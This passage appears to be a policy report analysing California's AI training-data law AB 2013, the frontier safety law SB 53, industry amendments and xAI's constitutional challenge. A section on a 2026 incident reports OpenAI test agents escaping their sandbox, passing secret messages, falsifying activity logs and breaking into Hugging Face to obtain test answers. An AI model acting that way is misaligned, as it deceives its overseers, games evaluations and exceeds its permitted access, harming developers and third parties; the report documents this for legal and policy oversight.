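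Anthropic's filing is slightly more useful to her because it mentions the company's crawler. If she runs her own web server, she can search the logs for a visit. A visit would show that the crawler reached her site, but Anthropic might have discarded the drawing before training. Finding no visit would also prove little, because Anthropic buys datasets too, and one of its suppliers could have copied the page. The model pages do not name the suppliers. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic describes the training data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet", together with public and private datasets and other sources.

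As a last resort, she can test the models by asking for a picture like hers. A model that can't reproduce her drawing may still have been trained on it, because models retain much that users can't get them to reproduce. A close match wouldn't prove that the model was trained on her drawing, either. Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models produced passages word for word that were absent from their training data, and something similar could conceivably happen with images.

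A rights holder who wants to know whether a model was trained on her work needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which lets her submit the work and get a yes-or-no answer from the developer. No current disclosure law requires this, and she would have to trust the answer. A court can order access to the data itself, and at least one federal court has let rights holders inspect OpenAI's training data, but only after they had sued.

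### Whether summaries this general help anyone

Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three filings they read is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how companies train. They blame weak enforcement as well as weak wording, and cite food labels as a warning. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* uses the same comparison to defend AB 2013, arguing that food manufacturers resisted nutrition labels for decades as AI companies now resist this law. The two arguments are compatible, because labels can be worth having even if many are wrong when nobody checks them.

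The Chamber of Commerce also objected in 2024 that knowing what data a model was trained on does not reveal how well it will perform a particular job. Shen and colleagues partly agree, because a developer can correct for a skewed dataset during training, or train a biased model on a balanced dataset. A representative dataset is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model. This is a serious problem for the Labor Federation's hope that the law would help expose biased systems. A model's results broken down by group would expose bias much better.

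Frontier-risk advocates learn little from the summaries either. Johnston faults the law for requiring developers to disclose when they began using datasets, but not whether those datasets contain information about biological weapons or questions used to test models. Topic 9, which covers what a developer cleaned out of its data and why, is broad enough to include the removal of dangerous biology papers. But the law seems to permit answers like OpenAI's "a variety of techniques," which doesn't indicate whether the company removed any such papers.

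Supporters never presented the law as complete. The Concept Art Association called it "an imperative first stone", and CAIDP describes it as "a basic transparency measure". On this view, a minimum duty is valuable because later laws can build on it. Johnston adds that writing the summary could force a company to find out what is in its data and leave a paper trail it might one day have to answer for. He doubts that this happened at Anthropic. An AI-text detector classified the entire filing as machine-written, and its title still began with "[DRAFT]".

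The paper-trail argument depends on companies making statements that could turn out to be false. OpenAI's claim that it first used its datasets in 2021 is such a statement, because a document produced in a lawsuit could contradict it. A statement that data "may include" copyrighted work is true whatever the data contain, so nobody can hold a company to it. Most answers in both filings are like this. The argument will stay weak until the attorney general or a court decides that a company required to say whether its data include something cannot answer that they "may".

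Oakland Privacy supported the bill in 2024 but worried that, without a set format, companies would publish documents too technical for ordinary readers. Instead, companies have published filings that anyone can understand but from which an engineer would learn almost nothing.

### A later bill for copyright owners

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that had softened AB 2013, introduced a more demanding bill in February 2025. *Assembly Bill No. 412* (California Legislature, 2025) concerned copyrighted material in generative AI training data. An early version would have let copyright owners sue a developer that failed to give them a required notice or list of materials. They could have claimed $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater, plus legal fees.

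The bill would have given the illustrator a way to ask about her own work and grounds to sue if the developer ignored her, neither of which AB 2013 provides. It stalled in 2025 and carried over to 2026, and the available record does not show that it became law.

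## California's frontier law and the disclosures dropped from it

In September 2024, the month he signed AB 2013, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much tougher bill on frontier models by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom then asked researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for advice. Their report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), endorsed no particular bill but favored more openness about both training data and safety. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report but omitted training-data disclosure. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

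### What the California Report asked for

The report identifies five subjects on which developers should disclose more, beginning with how they acquire data.

| Subject | Why the report wants openness | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Exclusive licenses can limit competition; the data may contain child sexual abuse material or content planted by attackers; owners may not have consented | Nothing |
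| Safety practices | Outsiders can see which safeguards a company uses against which risks | A published safety framework |
| Security practices | Model weights are valuable, and many other products depend on them | A description of how the company protects unreleased weights |
| Pre-deployment testing | Test results are early signs of a model's effects, but people may mistake them for proof of safety | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results |
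| Downstream impact | Information about actual use helps to locate harm and guide policy | Intended uses and restrictions, but nothing about actual use |

Data acquisition includes paying people to produce data, though none of the report's reasons concerns their pay or conditions.

Bommasani and colleagues expected companies to object that openness would expose trade secrets or weaken security. They replied that the industry could disclose much more with little harm to either. A fact that competitors already know, for example, has little value as a secret.

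The report cites average scores from the 2024 transparency index of 32% for data sources and 31% for measures to reduce risk. A legislator who wanted to correct the worst gaps in disclosure would therefore have had about as much reason to act on data as on safety.

The most likely reason SB 53 omits training-data disclosure is that California already had a law on it, AB 2013. The official summary in the California Legislature's text of the bill describes AB 2013 as existing law. The California Report says that "more dedicated visibility into data acquisition" would be useful despite AB 2013, but it also advises legislators to avoid duplicating duties. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, hoped AB 2013 would provide some of the transparency that SB 53 did not, according to CalMatters (2025).

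No version of SB 53 from July 2025 onward required training-data disclosure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as it stood on 8 July and the committee's own amendments, and neither includes such a requirement. The September version and the final law don't either. Legislators made their main concessions to industry during these months, so dropping a training-data requirement could not have been one of them.

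### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the total includes computing power used for later fine-tuning. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded the threshold in October 2025. Most of the law's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

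The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines dangerous levels of capability, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

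Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller companies list a few facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

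Other information goes only to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these documents through records requests. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report on incidents, without naming companies, but the law does not require one on internal use.

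The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty clause mentions only large developers.

These documents contain almost none of the information that harm-focused advocates want. The law's closest requirement to reporting performance across demographic groups is a list of supported languages, and a developer can list Tagalog without saying how well the model handles it. According to CalMatters, critics complain that the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out racism, sexism, disinformation and environmental damage.

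### What legislators removed

The staff analysis for a September hearing, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists thirteen ways legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". All thirteen appear in the enacted text. The table shows the changes that most affect what outsiders can learn or enforce. Details of the earlier wording come from the July analysis.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Enacted law |
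|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Reports on released models | Results of risk assessments; how long outside testers had access, whether they were independent and what limits they worked under | Summaries of assessments and results, and the extent of outside involvement |
| Reportable incidents | Any theft of model weights; loss of control that causes injury or damages property | Both count only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe |
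| Models covered | A large developer's foundation models generally | Only those above 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who assess or manage serious risks |
| False statements | Banned | Banned unless reasonable and in good faith |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

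The remaining changes added exemptions, narrowed definitions, blocked new local rules on catastrophic risk, and took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can now only recommend such updates to the legislature.

At least one change made the law stricter. The July version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered the number to 50. But legislators also narrowed the conduct that counts. The July list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", while the final law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that greatly helps a human hacker could fall outside the definition, although many companies' own frameworks cover this risk.

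The loss of public reports on internal use may matter most to frontier-risk advocates. The earlier bill would have given the public some answers to METR's questions about internal AI agents, incidents and automated research. Under the final law, a few state employees may receive a summary instead.

Requiring less detail about outside testers also goes against the California Report. Bommasani and colleagues wanted readers to know how much time and access testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could disclose. Under the enacted law, a company can report that an outside group tested the model without disclosing any of this.

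The $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model if the model caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that took $100 million of computing, the maximum fine would have been $10 million.

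### Who backed the narrower bill

The Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action and Encode, which campaigns on AI policy, sponsored SB 53. The September list of supporters includes frontier-risk groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, and one leading developer, Anthropic. It also includes Oakland Privacy, the Transparency Coalition and the state's labor federation, all of which had supported AB 2013.

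These three groups were therefore willing to support a bill with none of the harm-focused items. Because AB 2013 was already law, they gave up little by doing so. The list of supporters is also weak evidence that any of them accepted the final cuts, because committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after amendments published the week before.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress and other business groups opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. In a joint letter, the Chamber of Commerce and the two trade groups thanked Wiener for the recent amendments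 and asked for more, which is consistent with Winshell's account.

The letter objects to sending the state quarterly risk summaries, which it calls unnecessary and a target for hackers. It also argues that a $1 million fine is excessive for a paperwork error and asks for 60 days to correct violations. Its best argument is that the revenue threshold overlooks small companies, which can also build dangerous models. The California Report itself warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Legislators addressed this only in part, by requiring smaller frontier developers to report incidents and publish the short version of the transparency report.

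Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" it and many other frontier developers already followed. It argued that without a law, competition could push companies to disclose less. These existing practices help explain which disclosures stayed in the bill. Most leading developers already published frameworks and system cards, so requiring them added little work, whereas annual audits and public reports on internal use would have added much more.

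### The first alleged breach

The first public test of the law came in February 2026 and concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI rated the model "High" for cybersecurity but released it without safeguards its framework required. The law now gave such a complaint a legal basis. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) gives both sides of the argument.

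The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI said in the system card it published with the model that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

The defense also depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for that long. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in its tests, and that its internal safety advisers agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test and was relying on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

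Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. He is not neutral, but OpenAI's account does raise a legal problem for the company. If the system card changed the meaning of the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a revised framework and a justification. If the card only clarified the framework, OpenAI has to show that the framework always meant this. Good faith might not protect OpenAI either, because the law's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements and does not mention failure to follow a framework.

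The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little, letting a company write its own plan and change it as needed. Anyone making a similar accusation about internal use would need documents that the public cannot see.

The AI Accountability Lab has counted training summaries in the EU, but nobody seems to have published a similar count of SB 53 documents. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

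### An escaped model and no required report

The hearing was about an attack on Hugging Face that summer by experimental AI agents from OpenAI. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, the agents found a flaw that let them reach the internet. They left each other secret messages, falsified parts of their activity logs and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part. A state official told the committee that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

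KQED gives two reasons: the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is debatable. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exclusion applies to deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not cover the falsified logs. The state would still have to show that the logs revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

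The July version of the bill would have made a report more likely. It covered a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which an attack on a company's servers could well do. It also covered deception without requiring proof that the deception increased catastrophic risk. At least two of the amendments made for industry may therefore have determined whether OpenAI had to tell the state. The dropped audits would have made no difference because they were not due to begin until 2030. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

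OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and let METR and Redwood Research investigate it, but it set the terms. The investigators could examine only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, more than a month before that period began. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A legally required audit could have had a scope the company did not choose.

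Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, was asking the state to strengthen it. The request followed a damaging incident, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have accepted in 2025.

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August. In late September his office subpoenaed OpenAI and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in mid-November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests were under strict control while, for weeks, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

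The first page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law instead of SB 53. An SB 53 violation could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws. But SB 53's ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk, and a two-and-a-half-day attack on one company may be far below that level. The older laws do not require a catastrophe. California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53.

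### Redacting results that could help attackers

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The trade groups still objected, arguing that it would be better not to require disclosure of confidential information in the first place.

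Some redactions are easy to defend. If a developer finds that its model can break a widely used method of encryption, it can announce that the model has reached a dangerous level so that banks and governments can prepare, while redacting the model's method, which attackers could copy. The California Report similarly says that companies can safely publish general information about risks, but should first give details of a particular weakness to those who can fix it.

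SB 53 would almost certainly let the developer redact the method. It might not require the developer to mention the finding, because a model that helps people break encryption is not carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight.

Trade secrets are a harder case because they are the easiest justification to stretch, and a reader cannot tell whether a company removed a test result because it would help attackers or because it is embarrassing. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 requires companies to keep those copies but has no similar provision, so the attorney general would have to rely on general powers such as the subpoena. An automatic right to inspect redacted passages would discourage improper redactions without making dangerous details public.

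### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York already had its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The table draws on the California committee's September analysis to compare SB 53 with the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as first passed |
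|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Public report on each released model | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who assess or manage serious risks | Employees and contractors |
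| Training-data disclosure | No | None among the duties the committee described |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and said it was based on California's law, SB 53. CalMatters reported that New York planned to rewrite much of the act in 2026 to match California's language. Copying SB 53 would not have added a duty to disclose training data.

Illinois lawmakers were also considering proposals in 2025 for published safety protocols and annual audits by outside firms, according to Bommasani and colleagues, who do not mention training-data disclosure in describing them. SB 315, the state's later frontier AI measure, may differ from those proposals.

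## The lawsuit against California's training-data law

xAI sued to stop AB 2013 three days before the law took effect. The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets without payment, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. Its speech argument could also be used against SB 53, so several frontier-risk groups are defending AB 2013 in court, although that law requires no disclosures about catastrophic risk.

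### From the complaint to the appeal

xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now called SpaceXAI, filed its complaint against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it published a short, general summary of its data as a precaution. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued.

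To get the injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favored it. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win on any of its three claims. California had also argued that xAI had no standing to sue. The judge disagreed, because xAI had complied only in part, clearly wanted to disclose nothing more, and faced a state that would not rule out enforcement (PPC Land, 2026).

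xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July, and xAI put its case to the judges on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime. If the Ninth Circuit rules for California, xAI can still return to Judge Bernal's court with more evidence.

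### Whether the law takes trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources of the company's datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. In its example, many developers might collect court decisions from the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia, could build a better model. A rival that learned of the source could then do the same.

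xAI argues that AB 2013 is a taking under either of two legal tests. Under the simpler test, a law takes property if it removes the owner's right to exclude others from it. Exclusion is the whole point of a trade secret, so xAI says the court need not consider anything else. The other test weighs how far the law upsets expectations on which the owner invested, how much value it destroys and what kind of government action it is. xAI says it began building models in early 2023, before the bill existed, and expected state and federal law to protect its secrets.

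The argument about expectations is stronger for xAI's older models than for its newer ones. The company released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after Governor Newsom signed AB 2013, so it knew that it would have to publish something about their data, though it may have collected some of that data before he signed the law.

xAI had not identified a specific secret, so Judge Bernal did not have to decide whether publication would be a taking. Bloomberg Law quotes him criticizing the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and it had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large, or cleaned in a distinctive way. The legal-data example has the same weakness, because xAI explains what a developer might gain from Justia without saying that it uses Justia itself.

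xAI could fairly reply that naming a secret in a public complaint would destroy it. But its own motion points out that courts have issued protective orders for training data in other cases, so it could probably describe a dataset to the judge in confidence. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, and xAI may do better with evidence about particular ones.

CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming ownership of material it obtained from other people. The case law xAI cites weakens this objection, because it allows a new combination of public sources to be a trade secret. The filings by OpenAI and Anthropic are a bigger problem for xAI. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts summaries as general as theirs, xAI will probably have to show why a similar summary would reveal its secrets when its competitors managed to keep theirs.

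SB 53 is much less vulnerable to xAI's trade-secret claim because, unlike AB 2013, it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. If xAI wins on that claim, the ruling could therefore undo the training-data law but leave mostly intact the disclosures that frontier-risk advocates won.

The two laws' different treatment of trade secrets may also help explain why xAI sued over AB 2013 and not SB 53. xAI published its precautionary data summary inside its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, the kind of safety document that SB 53 requires. The lawsuit is clearer evidence that the company resists disclosure about data itself than its refusal to sign the EU code's Copyright chapter was. But the lawsuit does not prove that xAI is comfortable with safety disclosure, since SB 53 gave it less reason to sue.

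### Whether the law is too vague

A law violates the constitutional right to due process if an ordinary person cannot tell what it requires, or if it is so open-ended that it invites arbitrary enforcement. xAI points out that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", so a developer might treat all the public web pages it collected as one dataset or as thousands. The law also does not specify whether "yes" is a complete answer to the question about copyrighted material, or whether explaining a dataset's purpose requires a company to reveal how much it values the dataset.

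The judge conceded that the phrase "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone". But a precise list of topics follows it, and xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He left open the meaning of "training" and "development", terms the law seems to use inconsistently. He also declined to answer xAI's question about whether a company must report on systems it licenses or adapts from another developer, because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems.

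A small business that fine-tunes someone else's model might therefore have a better vagueness claim than xAI. California could settle most of these questions by issuing an official form, as the European Commission did.

### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent about facts as well as opinions. The test a court applies determines how strongly the government must justify a disclosure law.

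Strict scrutiny is the hardest test to pass, and few laws survive it. The state must have a compelling interest and the law must be narrowly tailored to it. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), courts apply intermediate scrutiny to much regulation of commercial speech. This test requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. It applies when the state requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". The requirement must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

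xAI wants strict scrutiny. It relies partly on *Riley* (1988), in which the Supreme Court applied that test to a law making professional fundraisers disclose what share of donations actually reached charity. That share is a plain fact, so *Riley* supports xAI's point that a disclosure law can be unconstitutional even if it requires only facts. But the Court treated fundraising for charity as fully protected speech, whereas xAI is offering a product.

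xAI also says the law discriminates by viewpoint. AB 2013 exempts certain systems for security, aircraft and defense, which in xAI's view means that California considers some purposes important enough to deserve secrecy and others not. The company adds that legislators wanted to expose "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and so to influence what Grok tells people.

In the excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Judge Bernal replies that the phrase about biased data came from the California Labor Federation, not from a legislator or the law. He found nothing in AB 2013 that regulates a model's output. xAI's argument has some basis, since an official analysis listed finding and reducing bias among the bill's benefits. However, much of the bias at issue is not political. Legal Advocates for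 Safe Science & Technology give the example of a model that predicts weekend traffic badly because its developer trained it only on weekday commutes.

### How the judge ruled on speech

AB 2013 requires companies to address the public directly. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Stolfi* (2025), such a law generally faces strict scrutiny unless it regulates commercial speech. Judge Bernal concluded that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI products. For example, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

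He then chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer*, the other more lenient test, because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He made this choice even though he said he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and noncontroversial. He also said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about a model's data.

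He was less sure that the law would survive a full trial. Evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers make important decisions, or that the law requires more than it needs to. xAI had therefore shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but not the likelihood required for an injunction.

xAI's motion does offer an alternative to data summaries. It says consumers care about how a model performs, and that test reports from developers or outside certifiers would help them more than a list of inputs. It cites its own model card for Grok 4 Fast, which reports tests for political bias and for the model's behavior when asked to give a wrong answer. But a test report cannot tell an author whether the company took her books.

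### What the appeal turns on

xAI's best argument on appeal is about the burden of proof, since under intermediate scrutiny the state must justify its law. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarizes the company's brief. xAI says that California relied only on "consumer curiosity", and that the judge agreed this was not enough but still refused the injunction, speculating that the state might prove a better justification later. If the state had not yet justified the law, xAI can reasonably ask why it should have to comply in the meantime.

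California answers that AB 2013 requires disclosure of facts that help people choose between products. The state calls this "classic commercial speech" in the brief quoted by MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It also wants the Ninth Circuit to use the *Zauderer* test, which would largely solve its problem with evidence because the state would need to show only a reasonable connection between the disclosures and its aims.

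Ninth Circuit precedent helps the state. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), a case about a notice to cell-phone buyers, the court held that *Zauderer* applies even when a law isn't meant to prevent deception. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology relies on that decision in its brief and asks the court to correct the judge's narrower reading.

The brief also answers xAI's claim that the summaries aren't commercial speech. It notes that xAI quoted the Supreme Court's definition of commercial speech as speech that only proposes a transaction, but left out "usually" from the Court's phrase "usually defined". xAI also says it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. The brief replies that a tobacco company has no economic motive to print health warnings either.

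Under intermediate scrutiny, the filings companies have already made would create a harder problem for California. If a summary as general as OpenAI's satisfies AB 2013, compliance hardly threatens anyone's secrets, but it also tells consumers very little, and the state may struggle to show that the law "directly advances" their interests. If the law requires much more detail, it is more useful, but xAI's arguments about trade secrets and excessive disclosure are stronger. The attorney general has not had to choose between these readings because he has not enforced the law.

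### How SB 53 would fare under the same tests

xAI's lawsuit does not challenge SB 53. The predictions in the table come from applying the three tests to the text of both laws.

| Test | AB 2013 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Would probably fail. Helping consumers compare products is useful but hard to call compelling. | The published parts would be at risk. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling aim, but the state might achieve it through confidential reports. |
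| Intermediate scrutiny | Uncertain. The state needs evidence that general summaries help consumers. | Better placed. The aim is weightier, and the size thresholds and redactions limit the burden. The state would still need evidence that publication reduces risk. |
| *Zauderer* | Would probably pass, because most topics call for facts. | Test results and product facts would probably pass. Judgments about catastrophic risk might not count as "purely factual and uncontroversial". |

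SB 53 may also have more difficulty qualifying for the two lenient tests. Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 as commercial speech because it informs customers, but SB 53 mainly protects people who may never use the product, such as the victims of a biological attack. SB 53 might still qualify, because courts have also upheld product disclosures that protect bystanders. One example in the joint brief is a label telling buyers that a product contains mercury and how to dispose of it safely.

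SB 53's confidential reporting requirements may be easier to defend than its publication requirements, because the court in *Stolfi* treated reporting to a government agency differently from addressing the public. The legislature's switch to confidential reports on internal AI use may have made that requirement more likely to survive a lawsuit.

### Facts, forecasts and the climate ruling

These laws might require a developer to state that it collected public web pages between 2018 and 2025, that its model correctly answered 40 of 100 questions about handling viruses, and that the model does not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The first two statements describe what the company did or measured, but the third is a judgment about the future, and competent experts could disagree about it.

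In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain controversial kinds of content. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports would have revealed the companies' opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". It also indicated that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might count as commercial speech. By that reasoning, the state might more easily require a developer to disclose its existing safety framework than its opinion on how likely a disaster is.

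The court ruled on two other California disclosure laws on 9 November 2026, nine days before xAI's argument. The US Chamber of Commerce, farming groups and state business groups had challenged both laws, as Stempel reported in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026). The table follows the summary in Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

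| What companies had to disclose | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Emissions from sources they own or control ("Scope 1") | The state may enforce it |
| Emissions from the electricity, heating and cooling they buy ("Scope 2") | The state may enforce it |
| Other indirect emissions, upstream and downstream of the company ("Scope 3") | Probably violates the First Amendment |
| Financial risks from climate change | Probably violates the First Amendment |

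The last of these requirements, from SB 261, resembles one in SB 53. It applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is also SB 53's threshold for large developers. According to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025), companies had to report every two years on their climate-related financial risks and how they intended to address them. SB 53 similarly requires companies to publish an account of future risks and a plan for dealing with them. A developer challenging SB 53 would probably start with this comparison.

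The disclosures that AB 2013 requires are more like the emissions figures that the court allowed, because most of them concern a company's own past conduct, such as when it collected data and whether it bought any.

The distinction between facts and forecasts doesn't fully explain the ruling, however, because Scope 3 emissions are not forecasts. They come from sources that other people own or control, so a company usually has to estimate them. If the need to estimate was part of the problem, some of AB 2013 is less secure than it looks. A developer knows when it ran its web crawler, but it may not know who owns the copyright in billions of pages or whether a supplier's dataset contains personal information.

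On two topics, AB 2013 also requires more than bare facts. Developers must explain how the datasets further the system's purpose and why they cleaned or changed the data. xAI singles out these two requirements on appeal. The joint brief replies that nobody disputes why developers clean data. That is true of removing duplicates, but less so of removing political content that a company considers biased. The Ninth Circuit could strike down these two requirements and keep the rest, much as it separated Scope 3 from the other emissions.

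### Where the comparison with climate reporting may fail

SB 53 concerns what a company's product might do to other people, whereas SB 261 concerned what climate change might do to a company's finances. That makes SB 53's reports more like product-safety warnings, which courts have often upheld. SB 261 also required a report on the whole business, while SB 53 requires one on each new frontier model, so the state can argue that SB 53's reports give customers information about a product they might use.

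Scientific disagreement about catastrophic AI risk could count against SB 53. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply *Zauderer* to a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, partly because reputable scientists disagreed about the danger. But weedkiller makers had to print a warning they disputed. SB 53 lets developers choose their own wording, so a developer that considers the risk negligible can publish that conclusion, explain it and describe its tests.

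Requiring companies to disclose facts is still likely to be legally safer for both groups. Frontier-risk advocates may do better to seek disclosure of test methods and results than of a company's overall conclusion about risk. Harm-focused advocates may do better to ask what a developer did, such as which sites it crawled, than why it did so.

### Who filed in support of California

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed their brief in July 2026 with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. The signers include:

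- Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53
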